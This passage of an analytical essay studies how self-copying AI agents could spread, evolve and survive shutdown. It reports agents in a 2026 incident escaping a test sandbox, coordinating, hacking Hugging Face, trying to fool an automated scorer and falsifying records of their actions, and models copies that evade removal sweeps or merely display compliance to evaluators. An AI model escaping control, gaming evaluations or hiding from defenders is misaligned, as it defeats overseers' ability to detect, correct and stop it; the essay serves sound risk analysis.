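An agent could get around the memory limit by splitting a model across several weak devices. In the Anthropic experiment by Zhou and Freeman, the model that ran on 15 TV boxes had 26 billion parameters, and the boxes cost about $55 each, according to Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an article in an investment newsletter. At that price, the hardware for one copy costs about $825. However, a model split this way needs every device that holds a piece of it. If each of the 15 is switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are available only 46% of the time. The agent could keep spare devices with the same pieces, but then each copy would need even more devices.

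### How scarce processors limit growth

In the simple model of births and deaths, a lineage whose copying rate *b* exceeds its removal rate *r* keeps growing unless it dies out early. In practice it would run short of machines. Suppose there are *K* machines that could run a copy, and *N* of them already do. If copies pick their targets at random from these machines, a fraction *N*/*K* of their attempts are wasted on machines that already have a copy, so the effective copying rate falls to *b*(1 − *N*/*K*). Growth stops when this equals *r*, which happens at

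*N* = *K*(1 − *r*/*b*).

With 10,000 suitable machines, a copying rate of 0.5 per day and a removal rate of 0.4 per day, the number of copies levels off at about 2,000. Defenders who remove copies almost as fast as they appear therefore keep most of the machines free of them, but never eliminate the lineage.

The number of suitable machines can also affect the copying rate. If copies have to search the whole internet for targets, halving the number of suitable machines roughly halves the rate at which they find one. In the example, *b* would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, which is less than *r*, and the lineage would die out. Scarce hardware can therefore prevent an outbreak as well as limit its size. This may be the situation today. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors, and they think the main obstacle to self-copying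 outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable servers that an agent can also break into.

The speed of copying seems to be a smaller obstacle. In the tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a report by the security firm Mandiant. A lineage that doubled every hour would fill 10,000 machines in about 13 hours. A real lineage would grow much more slowly, since the agents in the tests knew where their target was and most attempts still failed. Even so, people responding by hand would probably have little time to act if suitable machines were plentiful.

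Smaller models spread more easily because more machines can run them and there is less to transfer. A home connection that would take more than nine days to upload a terabyte can upload a 15 GB file in a little over three hours. But a smaller model can usually do less, and it is likely to be worse at some of the tasks that spreading requires. Suppose a small model could run on a million machines. At the same rates as before, its population would level off at 200,000 copies. If its weaker skills lowered *b* from 0.5 to 0.41, the population would level off at about 24,000, and if they lowered *b* below 0.4, the lineage would die out even with a million machines available.

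Results from Air and colleagues show how this trade-off is shifting. In the Qwen3.5 generation, the 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task, and the 35-billion-parameter model never succeeded. In the next generation, a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 33%. The samples were small (fewer than 50 runs each) and the models used different scaffolds, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, a newer model did at least as well as an older one more than four times its size. Any estimate of *K* based on the hardware a capable model needs today may therefore soon be too low.

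### Disabling a worm and eradicating it

Defenders have faced spreading programs with no shutdown point before. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that reached an estimated 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Each copy checked whether another was already running on the same machine, but Morris had programmed it to keep running anyway one time in seven, so copies accumulated and the machines became very slow. He had no way to recall the worm, and although a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, the network was so badly disrupted that they arrived too late to be of much use.

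Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day, and it was gone within days. They had no single place to shut it off, but circumstances helped them. The worm ran only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it, and fixing the flaws it used kept it from returning. The internet was also small, and skilled administrators looked after most of its machines.

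Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited a month earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. Every day, infected machines worked out a list of 250 website names from the date and checked them for new instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers worked out the same names and registered or blocked them first, which required help from only a few of the organisations that manage name endings such as .com. A later version produced 50,000 names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries, so the coalition needed help from all over the world. That version also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, which blocking names couldn't prevent.

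The coalition largely succeeded. Defenders made sure nobody could do much with Conficker, and it never did the damage that many people had feared. But six years after the worm appeared, about a million machines still carried it.

That was enough against Conficker because its copies depended on outside instructions to do anything new. The first lineage above similarly depends on its model provider. If the provider stops answering, the scaffold files remain on thousands of servers but do nothing unless someone connects them to another model. The second lineage would be harder to disable because each copy uses its own model to choose its next action. Defenders would have to remove the copies or isolate the machines they run on.

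The record of computer viruses and worms may still be reassuring. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls them the closest analogue to "feral" AIs, meaning AIs that reproduce in the wild without human control. He argues that a new virus gives its creator a temporary advantage, but defenders catch up long before it has infected every computer. This contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome or a permanent winner. Boudry expects the same with feral AIs, and thinks well-aligned AIs would help hunt them down. He thinks feral AIs could threaten humanity's existence only if one of them improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

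Boudry, like Kurzweil, expects defenders to contain feral AIs rather than eradicate them. He accepts that they would probably be very hard to stamp out completely, and points out that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. The malware record supports his view fairly well for programs that need people to write each new version, because those people work at about the same speed as the defenders. It is weaker evidence about agents that can look for a way round each new defence themselves. A great deal would depend on whether the defenders' AIs were better than the feral ones. Given the hardware figures above, they probably would be, at least at first, because defenders can openly use the largest models and the best processors.

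### Copying ability in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute reports that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Air and colleagues published their demonstration of self-copying in May 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026).

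The UK AI Security Institute's figure comes from tests of the separate skills that copying requires. The institute explains that a model that failed some of these tests probably couldn't replicate, but passing all of them wouldn't prove that it could. It also reports that the improvement has come only in controlled, simplified environments, and that it found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

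The Hugging Face incident was serious, but it did not involve an evolving or self-sustaining lineage. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) is an account by one of the independent investigators, who had thought that one original agent might have created several helpers. The investigators found about 1,200 separate agents that had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 of them worked together against Hugging Face. They were trying to pass their test, and most were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that the model "wasn't malicious" and was doing what its training had optimised it to do (*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

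In this case there was a shutdown point, because the agents depended on models that OpenAI was running. OpenAI stopped the evaluation runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It could do so without cutting off any customers, since it had never released that model. But OpenAI, the only company that could stop all the agents, didn't know it needed to until its security alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it publicly, without knowing whose agents were behind it.

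Cotra worries about a version of this that the company doesn't discover. In August 2026 she forecast that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company, and that they might then tamper with the systems meant to detect it. Some agents in the July incident had already experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions, though only to deceive the scorer. A company with a hidden deployment would still own every machine involved and could in principle turn them all off, but it might not know that it should. Even if it suspected something, turning off everything it runs would be a drastic step.

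Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, responded to the incident with a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Such a requirement makes sense for hosted models, where the developer may be the shutdown point and should be able to act quickly. It would do little about copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, because the developer doesn't control them.

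### Doubts about cost and scale

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research and co-wrote the May 2026 study, believes the world is close to a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also includes the view of the security expert O'Reilly, who thinks the size of the models would give them away. He says that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine would be very easy to notice. He also knew of no case in which anyone had done this in the wild with a model running on the hijacked machines themselves.

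Air and colleagues partly answer this objection. Servers that can run a large model are often ones where people regularly move such models, so a 100 GB transfer may not look unusual there. Their agents also varied the transfer method, sometimes downloading the weights from a public site instead of sending them from the previous machine. O'Reilly's objection is stronger for an ordinary office network, but few machines there could run the model. For a 15 GB model, his objection is much weaker on any network.

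Other experts doubt that the most capable models could spread at all. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that self-copying by something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos is not currently feasible, because it would need too many resources. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, described what Palisade had built as "a worm with a planner attached", though he found the speed of improvement new. Both descriptions fit the hardware figures. A model that needs a dozen or more data-centre processors can run in only a few places, and their operators would probably notice it.

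Watkins considers criminals who use AI agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack a more realistic concern for the near future than a model roaming the internet by itself. This seems right for now. Criminals who want to steal data or collect ransoms have to stay in contact with the copies, or at least receive what they take, and defenders can attack that channel, as they did with Conficker. But defenders might have no such channel to attack if the agent had escaped its owner's control, or if the owner had released it only to cause damage, with no plan to stay in contact.

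## When natural selection can act on AI copies

The birth-death model treats all copies as alike. But some copies may spread faster than others, and if they pass on whatever makes them faster, the lineage will change as it grows. Defenders could then face copies quite different from the agent that first copied itself. This process is evolution by natural selection, which doesn't require genes or cells.

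*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's theory to three conditions: members of a population differ from one another (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents (heredity). The argument that selection would make AI agents selfish starts from the same conditions, which a population can meet to varying degrees.

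These conditions are very general. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so a text file could carry heritable traits as well as DNA does. He also pointed out that competition for scarce resources isn't necessary. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the total. An AI lineage could therefore start to evolve long before it ran short of machines to run on.

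### Lewontin's conditions applied to AI copies

AI copies that differ at all will probably differ in fitness. In the birth-death model, a variant grows at its copying rate minus its removal rate (*b* − *r*), so any trait that changes either rate can affect its fitness. The timing of copies matters as well as their number. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes two types of organism that each split into two, one type sooner than the other. If the faster type splits after one day and the slower type after two, a single ancestor of the faster type will have 1,024 descendants after ten days, while one of the slower type will have 32, even though every individual of both types had exactly two offspring.

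Fitness also depends on the environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues in which an enzyme repeatedly copied RNA molecules. When the researchers added a substance that slows copying, a mutant RNA doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary kind every 4.1 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. Likewise, a difference between two AI copies might have no effect on their spread until their environment changed.

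Heredity doesn't require exact copying. Godfrey-Smith notes that offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. But a difference is inherited only if it is in something the parent passes on. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that builds another machine from a blueprint and then gives it a copy of the blueprint. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* explains that damage to the blueprint for the parts that do the building and copying makes the offspring sterile, while a change to the blueprint for an extra part with some other function passes to all later generations. Offspring don't inherit a change made to the machine but not to its blueprint.

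An AI agent's blueprint is whatever it transfers when it copies itself. Alice's OpenClaw agent would have passed on an edit to its personality files, but not an edit to its installation of the software, because the copy ran on a fresh installation.

Variation is harder to come by, because computers copy files almost perfectly.

### The Price equation

An equation named after the scientist George Price shows why variation matters so much. It splits the change in the average value of any trait, from one generation to the next, into two parts:

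Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a copy's value for the trait, and *z̄* is the average over all copies. A copy's relative fitness, *w*, is the number of surviving descendants it leaves divided by the average number, so a copy with *w* = 2 leaves twice the average. Δ*z* is the difference in trait value between a copy and its offspring.

The first term, the covariance between fitness and the trait, measures selection. It is positive if copies with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term measures the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, giving more weight to parents with more offspring.

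For example, *z* could be the number of hosting companies whose sign-up procedures a copy has in its notes. Copies with a higher *z* leave more descendants.

| Copy | *z* | Surviving descendants | *w* | (*w* − 1) × (*z* − *z̄*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average in the last column is the covariance. If every copy passes on its notes unchanged, the transmission term is zero and the average number of companies known rises by 0.5. Counting the descendants directly gives the same result, because two of the eight know one company and six know three, which averages 2.5.

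Now suppose copies shorten their notes before passing them on and lose half an entry on average. The transmission term is then −0.5, and the average stays at 2. The population has variation, heredity and differences in fitness, yet it doesn't change. Godfrey-Smith uses a similar case, which he credits to Robert Brandon, to show that Lewontin's conditions don't quite guarantee evolution.

If all the copies are identical, *z* equals *z̄* for each of them, so every entry in the last column is zero, and so is the covariance, whatever the fitness values. Removing 10, 500 or 990 of a thousand identical copies therefore can't change any trait of the agent. A clean-up leaves fewer copies, perhaps running in safer places, but they will behave exactly as the removed ones did. If they also copy themselves exactly, the transmission term is zero too, and the lineage does not change.

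Even when copies differ, removing some of them is not enough for evolution. Godfrey-Smith calls it culling when one type dies faster than another and neither reproduces. Culling changes the mix of types, but selection can build on that change only if the survivors make more copies.

### Where differences between copies could come from

In living things, copying errors are an important source of variation. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) puts the error rate for DNA at about one in a hundred million bases per generation. At that rate, each new copy of a model with 500 billion weights would have about 5,000 wrong weights. But an agent can compare checksums, which are short codes computed from a whole file, and repeat any transfer that went wrong. A common 256-bit checksum has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of missing a random error. Heritable differences between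 AI copies would therefore have to come mainly from sources other than copying errors.

An agent with access to its own weights could train them further on a record of its successes, and any copies it made afterwards would start with what it had learned. It could save the changes as an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts how a model behaves, or merge two models by combining their weights. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists both as ways AI systems could preserve and recombine useful changes. However, training a model usually takes more memory than running it, so a copy on a hijacked machine might not be able to train itself further.

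Edited instructions and accumulated notes seem more likely sources of variation in the near future, because an agent can change a text file on any machine. Two copies that start out identical will meet different problems, so their notes may differ within an hour. These notes can contain useful skills, but also mistakes and misunderstandings about the agent's purpose. Small changes in wording can affect performance enough for selection to act on them. Systems such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt have produced better instructions for language models by varying the instructions, testing the results and keeping the best, although people set the test in those systems.

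Compression also produces variation. A copy that moves to a smaller machine may have to quantise its weights, which means storing them less precisely. At half a byte each, a stored weight can take only 16 values. The copy can't recover the lost detail from its own file, so its descendants inherit the rounding. But copies that compress the same weights in the same way end up with the same file, so quantising produces a few distinct types rather than a steady supply of new ones. Shortening notes has less predictable results, because each copy may leave out something different.

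Agents could also borrow code. Bacteria often become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes from other bacteria that are already resistant, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports the suggestion that a language model could similarly predict what it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that provides it. One copy could also send a useful trick to all the others, so the trick could spread without anyone making a new copy. But such sharing makes the copies more alike, so selection has fewer differences to act on.

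The largest changes would come from deliberate redesign. In a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents modify their own code, test the resulting variants and keep the successful ones for later generations. An agent could also make a large change in a single step by replacing its model. In tests by Air and colleagues, some agents did this by installing Qwen in place of their own weights.

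A deliberate change can still be part of Darwinian evolution. Some definitions require variation to be random, but Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement. He says only that natural selection may explain less of the outcome when the variation is directed. If an agent designs an excellent successor on the first attempt, the agent's design work explains most of the successor's quality.

The self-copying that researchers have demonstrated so far involved little natural selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who are among the researchers most worried about AI evolution, write in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that such copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could lead to evolution. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), want regulators to have a measurable threshold for when an AI system has become able to evolve. The Price equation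 suggests measuring how much the copies differ, how much those differences affect their spread, and how reliably the copies pass the differences on.

### How fast AI copies could evolve

Evolution by random mutation is slow. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene that lets its bearers have 3% more offspring. Such a gene usually disappears by chance early on, but if it survives, it takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. That is about 19,000 years for humans, at 25 years per generation, but only 32 days at one hour per generation, which is roughly how long copying took in the tests by Air and colleagues.

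AI copies could keep up that pace only while there were free machines. After that, each new copy would have to wait for an old one to be removed. Yudkowsky likewise argues that tiny self-copying machines would go through very few generations and hardly evolve if they filled all the available space and never died. In the earlier example with a removal rate of 0.4 per day, a copy lasts 2.5 days on average, so 768 generations would take a little over five years. A trait with a 30% advantage would need fewer than a hundred generations, or about eight months at most.

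But AI copies wouldn't have to rely on random mutation. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the view of Müller and colleagues that AI systems could inherit what their predecessors learned and improve themselves by design. For example, an AI agent's copies can inherit its notes, whereas children aren't born knowing what their parents learned. This kind of inheritance is often called Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

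*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares these routes mathematically. In its model, each member of a population chooses between two actions, and chance determines which action succeeds for the whole population in each generation. Suppose that both actions used to succeed equally often, and that one of them now succeeds 70% of the time. A lineage whose members all choose the better action will eventually die out, because in some generation that action will fail for all of them. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 70% of the members choose the better action.

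Suppose one member in a million belongs to a lineage that already behaves in the best way, and the rest still split evenly. If behaviour is fixed at birth, selection takes about 195 generations to close nine-tenths of the gap between the population's average behaviour and the best behaviour. If no member behaves in the best way and there are no mutations, selection never closes the gap, because there is no best behaviour to spread. If the rest can learn, and each generation passes on enough to close a tenth of the remaining gap, closing nine-tenths takes 22 generations, even if no member behaved in the best way at the start.

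Lo and Zhao also consider agents that create several variants of themselves in each generation and keep the best. With ten variants, if the luckiest possible variant closes half of the remaining gap, the same improvement usually takes about four generations. These figures optimistically assume that learning and new variants always move towards the best behaviour. A real agent can learn the wrong lesson and pass it on. Lo and Zhao find that when agents judge their variants against the wrong target, trying more variants only takes them to that target faster. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this, but may be slow.

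Redesign may not improve fitness. With exact inheritance, the transmission term in the Price equation is zero, so selection alone can't lower average fitness in a fixed environment. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that this guarantee disappears when AIs design their own successors, because the successors can be much worse than their parents. In Harris's model, average fitness can fall towards zero. He proves that average fitness will reach the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. The copies preserve a good design while other descendants try out changes.

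Natural selection needs new variants, so exact copying hinders evolution when every copy is exact. When only some copies are exact, exact copying helps evolution by preserving successful variants long enough for them to spread.

When changes are frequent and mostly harmful, the variant that makes the most copies may not leave the most working ones. Suppose a finely tuned agent makes ten copies, but moving to new machines ruins six of them, leaving four. A sturdier agent that makes six and loses one leaves five. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. Early AI lineages might therefore evolve to be hard to break before they become especially capable.

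### Why an agent might keep its copies identical

An agent that cares about its aim has a reason to prevent its lineage from evolving. Omohundro's warning about self-modification applies equally to copies, because a copy with a different aim would use up machines and might work against the original. The agent could make only exact copies, compare their checksums regularly and delete any that had changed. The copies might cooperate, since they share the aim and each would rather be deleted than see it fail.

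In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about self-copying machines. He stresses that the Price equation depends on covariance, which is small when the copies are nearly alike, even if their slight differences correlate strongly with fitness. He describes a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt each machine's instructions so that a single wrong bit would scramble them completely. Each new machine would also receive the original instructions, so it would not pass on mistakes in its own construction.

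Some faults might get through, but they would rarely help a machine to spread. Yudkowsky imagines a fault that cuts the time a machine needs to copy itself from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, an advantage of one part in a hundred million. The fault would take about 70,000 years to spread through 100,000 machines, according to the formula that gave the figure of 768 generations.

This objection is strong, and it probably holds for an agent that can pursue its aim indefinitely without changing anything. A lineage of such agents could contain millions of copies and still not evolve. But few agents are likely to be able to do this, and the copies could begin to differ anyway for several reasons.

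A single mistake might be enough for natural selection to act on AI copies. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader imagines self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them from copying after a while. If a fault disables the circuit in one machine and its offspring inherit the fault, they will multiply without limit. Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about complex adaptations, which take many rounds of selection to build, whereas breaking a safeguard takes only one. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a copy whose checking routine had failed, although other copies might still detect the failure.

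Copies also have to communicate to police each other by comparing checksums, and their messages would help defenders find them. Copies that stay silent to hide can't tell when one of them has changed. Copies that do communicate would also have to agree on which version was right, which could be difficult if two groups had been apart for some time.

#### The difficulty of checking a successor

An agent might also change itself to fix weaknesses, adapt to new defences or get better at its task. It can use a checksum to confirm that a copy is exact, but not to check whether an improved successor still has the same aim.

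*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies an idealised form of this problem. A tiling agent approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. For example, an agent that acts only when it can prove an action is safe might want to build a successor with the same axioms and rule. It can't foresee every action the successor will consider, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

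Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents an agent from proving in general that whatever a successor with the same axioms proves safe is safe. The theorem states that a formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true" only for claims that it can already prove. The agent can therefore approve only those of the successor's actions that it could prove safe itself, which defeats the purpose of letting the successor decide. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could trust only one with still weaker axioms, so the axioms would weaken with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle, and they found technical workarounds that only partly solve it.

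The theorem itself probably wouldn't stop a real AI agent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, a point it credits to Stuart Armstrong, and sketches conditions under which such agents would preserve their properties. In any case, today's agents don't prove that their actions are safe.

Nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its weights, so an agent would have to test its successor. Even if the successor behaves as intended in 1,000 test situations, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). A thousand copies that each faced ten such situations a day might then fail 30 times a day. A very cautious agent would therefore not change at all. An agent that accepted some risk would probably produce successors with slightly different aims, and they would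 face the same choice about their own successors.

#### Aims that refer to "me"

Copies with the same instructions can have different goals. If two copies are instructed to keep a certain website running, they share a goal, and either has a reason to give up its machine if that helps the website. But if each is instructed to keep itself running, their goals differ because each has a different instance to preserve, and they are rivals if only one machine is left. Copies instructed to "help my user" also have different goals once they have different users.

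The two copies may still match bit for bit, so this kind of conflict is not itself variation, but it removes much of the reason to keep them alike. Each copy benefits from any change to itself that helps it hold on to a machine, and neither has a reason to accept deletion because it has changed. They might still cooperate at first, since each can expect the other to reason exactly as it does, but they can rely on this less as their notes diverge.

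It is uncertain how common such aims would be. Hao and Ho's experiment suggests that training can affect what a model takes "I" to mean. An agent that identified with its weights or its goal would have little reason to compete with its copies, but one that identified with a single running instance might have a strong reason to.

#### Changes that new hardware requires

An agent that insists on exact copies can use only machines large enough for its full model. It couldn't have spread to any of the household devices in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. An agent may therefore have to choose between keeping its copies identical and having more of them.

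The essay *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* argues that even a single AI would evolve if it maintained itself without people. Its hardware would wear out, and it would have to manufacture new parts, no two of which would be exactly alike. The parts would therefore form a population, and variants that were more likely to be reproduced would become more common. According to the essay, anyone who denies this must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage.

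That argument shows only that the covariance is unlikely to be exactly zero. Yudkowsky objects that it may be too small to matter, and a large number of variants doesn't rule this out, because most of them might make almost no difference. The argument also concerns an AI that runs its own factories, not an agent on rented or hijacked servers. The need to fit onto smaller machines is a more immediate source of variation and produces much larger differences.

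### Identical copies and evolving copies

Whether AI copies evolve depends partly on the agent. An agent with a fixed task, a goal that doesn't refer to the agent itself, and plenty of suitable machines could produce a large, coordinated group of identical copies. An agent that learns while running, competes with its own copies, or must adapt itself to fit whatever machines it can find is more likely to produce a diverse population.

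The danger from a group of identical copies depends on the original agent's aim and abilities. If the original would do little harm with a thousand machines, the group will also do little harm. The copies can divide up work and make sacrifices for one another without much risk of betrayal, but the group's aim won't drift, and its members share every weakness.

A diverse population may be less able to act together, because its members compete and could expose one another to defenders. But the population can become dangerous even if the original agent was not. Defenders learn less about the other copies by studying one, and a measure that stops most copies may fail against a few. What defenders know about the original agent may also be out of date after a few hundred generations.

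A developer could build an agent that runs only if its files match an approved version. This would make it much harder for the agent's copies to evolve, but if the approved version is itself misaligned, the check would still let its copies run.

A coordinated group of copies can also become a diverse population if the copies lose contact, because they can no longer compare files or agree on changes. After months of keeping their own notes and making their own repairs, some may treat the others as rivals.

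## Why incomplete shutdown would favour copies that resist it

If defenders remove only some copies of a varied lineage, the copies they miss may share traits that made them harder to find or stop. Those copies pass the traits on as they multiply, so defenders face more copies like them in the next clean-up. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made this argument in April 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that an imperfect containment measure against an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency". According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they therefore want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

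Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay, illustrates the idea with Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, can't stop it, and splits it with an axe, after which both halves keep fetching water. Copying alone creates this danger, and natural selection adds another, because the brooms best at dodging the axe are the ones that multiply.

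### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. AI agents make copies of themselves.
2. The copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit.
3. People try to stop the copies but miss some.
4. Whether a copy gets through depends partly on the inherited differences.

If all four conditions hold, the traits that help copies survive a shutdown attempt become more common, other things being equal, and the same measure stops a smaller share of the copies each time.

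The fourth premise can fail, because a measure can miss copies purely by chance, for example if their machines were off that day. If every copy has the same chance of surviving, the survivors are a random sample of the lineage, so it is slightly too strong to say that any imperfect control selects for escape. In practice, though, most measures recognise copies by something specific, such as a file, an account or a pattern of network traffic, and copies may well differ in these respects.

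Müller and his co-authors also claim that imperfect control selects for escape more strongly than for anything else. Whether that is true depends on the share of copies the control removes. If a measure removes 90% of ordinary copies, a copy that it never catches has a tenfold advantage, and few other traits could matter as much. If it removes only 5%, the advantage is about 5%, and a trait that doubled the speed of copying would matter far more.

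### Five sweeps

Suppose a lineage has 10,000 copies, and 1% of them carry a heritable trait that makes them harder to remove. The trait could be a line in their notes recommending a hosting company that is slow to answer complaints. Each sweep removes 90% of the ordinary copies and 30% of the resistant ones. The survivors then multiply, all at the same rate, until there are 10,000 copies again.

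| Sweep | Resistant share before | Share of all copies removed | Copies left | Resistant share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 89% | 1,060 | 6.6% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 86% | 1,396 | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 70% | 2,987 | 78% |
| 4 | 78% | 43% | 5,656 | 96% |
| 5 | 96% | 32% | 6,762 | 99.4% |

The first sweep leaves 990 of the 9,900 ordinary copies and 70 of the 100 resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from 1% to 6.6%. A resistant copy is seven times as likely as an ordinary one to survive a sweep (70% against 10%), so each sweep multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies by seven. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 2,401 to 99 after four sweeps. Regrowth doesn't change it, because both kinds multiply equally fast.

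The defenders do the same thing in every sweep, but the first removes 89% of the copies and the fifth only about 32%. The early results give little warning of this decline, because the second sweep removes nearly as large a share as the first, even though a third of the copies are resistant by the end of it. Defenders would learn more by examining the surviving copies than by counting the ones they removed.

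A more thorough sweep can speed up the shift toward resistant copies. If defenders improve the method to remove 99% of ordinary copies but still only 30% of resistant ones, the resistant share reaches 41% after one sweep and 98% after two. The improvement still gives defenders more time, because the first sweep leaves 169 copies instead of 1,060, and they need almost six doublings to recover instead of just over three. Defenders would have to use that time to find something that works on the resistant copies.

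### No copy has to want to survive

In this example, no copy needs to want to survive, or even to know that anyone is trying to remove it. The first copy to write down the name of the slow hosting company may have chosen it for its low prices. Its descendants read the note, rent servers there and survive more sweeps than other copies. An observer who sees only the fifth sweep might think the lineage is deliberately hiding.

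The psychologist Peter J. Marshall makes a similar point about rabbits in an article reported by Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*. Natural selection has probably favoured running away from foxes, without any individual rabbit being instructed to stay alive. Great harm doesn't require intention either. Cyanobacteria, an example from Müller and his co-authors that The Brighter Side of News mentions, changed the Earth's atmosphere through photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life.

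The argument therefore doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, and the philosopher Boudry accepts it while rejecting that thesis. The two could still reinforce each other, since an agent with a reason to keep running would look for good hiding places.

Selection can favour evasion even when people restrict copying instead of deleting copies. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of AI systems in which four heritable types compete. People evaluate the systems and allow fewer new copies of any they judge to be serving itself. A self-directed type puts everything into copying itself. A compliant type gives up 10% of its growth to help people. A "display" type serves itself but gives up 15% to look compliant, and an "escape" type gives up 20% to copy itself through channels that people don't control. People misjudge one in ten of the self-directed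 and compliant systems.

Which type grows fastest depends on the size of the penalty. If people cut copying by 10% for systems that fail the evaluation, the self-directed type grows fastest, because the penalty slows its growth less than compliance would. At 30%, the compliant type grows fastest. At 90%, the display type does, because the evaluators penalise a tenth of the compliant systems by mistake. This reduces the compliant type's growth to about 82% of the maximum, compared with 85% for the display type. The compliant type grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

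The upper limit on the penalty comes from the evaluators' mistakes, so it isn't a reason for defenders to be lenient. If evaluators misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, compliance would beat display and escape however severe the penalty. But if looking compliant took fewer resources than being compliant, display would beat compliance at every penalty, even if evaluators never penalised a compliant system by mistake. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows what resources each strategy would really need, but they help show that a display type can spread without any intention to deceive. This has already happened with evolved computer programs that behaved differently under test.

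### Antibiotics and pesticides

Müller and his co-authors support their general rule mainly by pointing out that bacteria and pests have quickly evolved resistance to antibiotics and pesticides. *Suppression of bacteriocin resistance using live, heterospecific competitors* describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers treated bacteria with a high dose of a bacteriocin, a toxin that some bacteria make to kill others. Resistant cells came to make up 87.6% of the target population.

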